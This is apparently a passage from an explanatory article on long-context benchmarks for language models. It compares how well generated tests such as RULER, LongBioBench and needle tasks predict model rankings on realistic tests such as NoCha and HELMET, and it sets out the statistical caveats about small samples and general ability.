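The five models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1, although their NoCha scores are far lower. RULER scores therefore predicted which of these models would do better on NoCha, but a high RULER score does not mean that a model can judge claims about a novel. Five models is also a small sample, and the order of the last three means little because they all scored below chance. A model that usually answers "true" can score below chance because it gets most of the true claims right but very few complete pairs.

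People find the task easy. Readers who knew the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97%). Those labels were for single claims, so the readers' accuracy on pairs might be nearer 95%, still far above the 55.8% scored by GPT-4o, the best model tested.

For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book they needed. They judged that about 48% of these pairs required the whole book, 40% a longer passage, and 12% only a sentence or two. The commercial models were right on 41.6% of the whole-book pairs, 47.6% of the longer-passage pairs, and 59.8% of the sentence-or-two pairs, though the last figure is rough because that group has only about 15 pairs. Even claims that depended on a sentence or two were much harder than a needle test. One reason may be that a sentence in a novel blends into its surroundings more than a needle does in unrelated text. The scoring is also stricter, because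 a model must judge both claims in a pair correctly. A model that judged 77% of single claims correctly would get only about 60% of the pairs if its errors were independent.

Realistic tests can also overstate ability, because a model gets credit for a correct label even when its reason is wrong. Karpinska and colleagues examined the explanations models gave for correct labels and found mistakes in 17% of those from Claude 3 Opus and 66% of those from Gemini Flash 1.5.

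### Correlations from 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues report that, for 12 models at 128,000 tokens, LongBioBench has a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET and 0.559 with RULER. LongBioBench, an entirely generated test, can therefore rank models much like HELMET, a collection of mostly realistic tasks. Both correlations are uncertain with so few models, and a standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.55 to 0.96 for HELMET and about 0 to 0.86 for RULER. The HELMET correlation is also for the benchmark as a whole, and its categories rank models differently.

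*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) found that scores on its own needle test had a rank correlation of 0.95 with average scores across several realistic benchmarks. Its own calculation test reached 0.94. Among existing tests, GSM-Infinite reached 0.70 and the generated part of OOLONG only 0.17. Refusals and missing answers lowered many OOLONG scores, which may partly explain its low correlation. The paper's own tests have an advantage in this comparison because they were chosen to represent the skills that realistic tasks require.

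By contrast, *CoPE* (2026), a study of how models encode the position of each token, found that every method it compared scored almost perfectly on two of RULER's needle tasks from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The same methods' scores on realistic tasks differed considerably. On InfiniteBench's Math.Find, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Because the methods scored nearly the same on each of these tests, the results could not predict which method would do better on realistic tasks.

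General ability can also produce a high correlation between tests. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Stanford's long-context leaderboard matched general ability tests about that closely. A correlation of 0.8 between a generated test and a realistic one may therefore mean only that stronger models do better on both. Studies that include both very weak and very strong models will tend to find such a correlation.

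Comparing models of similar ability reduces this problem. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) studied how small design choices affect a model's ability to handle longer inputs. Scores on most short tasks poorly predicted scores on HELMET and RULER at 32,000 tokens, though one programming test appeared to be an exception. A long-context test therefore adds information when comparing models like these.

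*TrajLong* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using five versions of Qwen3-14B with different additional training. Scores on MRCR, which requires a model to reproduce one of several similar replies, had a correlation of 0.72 with BrowseComp, a test of web research, but negative correlations with two programming benchmarks. CorpusQA had correlations of 0.70 and 0.50 with the same two. This pattern would fit the idea that finding one item and combining many are separate skills that matter for different work. However, if two tests ranked five models at random, their correlation would be 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. *TrajLong* compares many pairs of tests, so some of its correlations would probably look this strong even if none of the tests were related.
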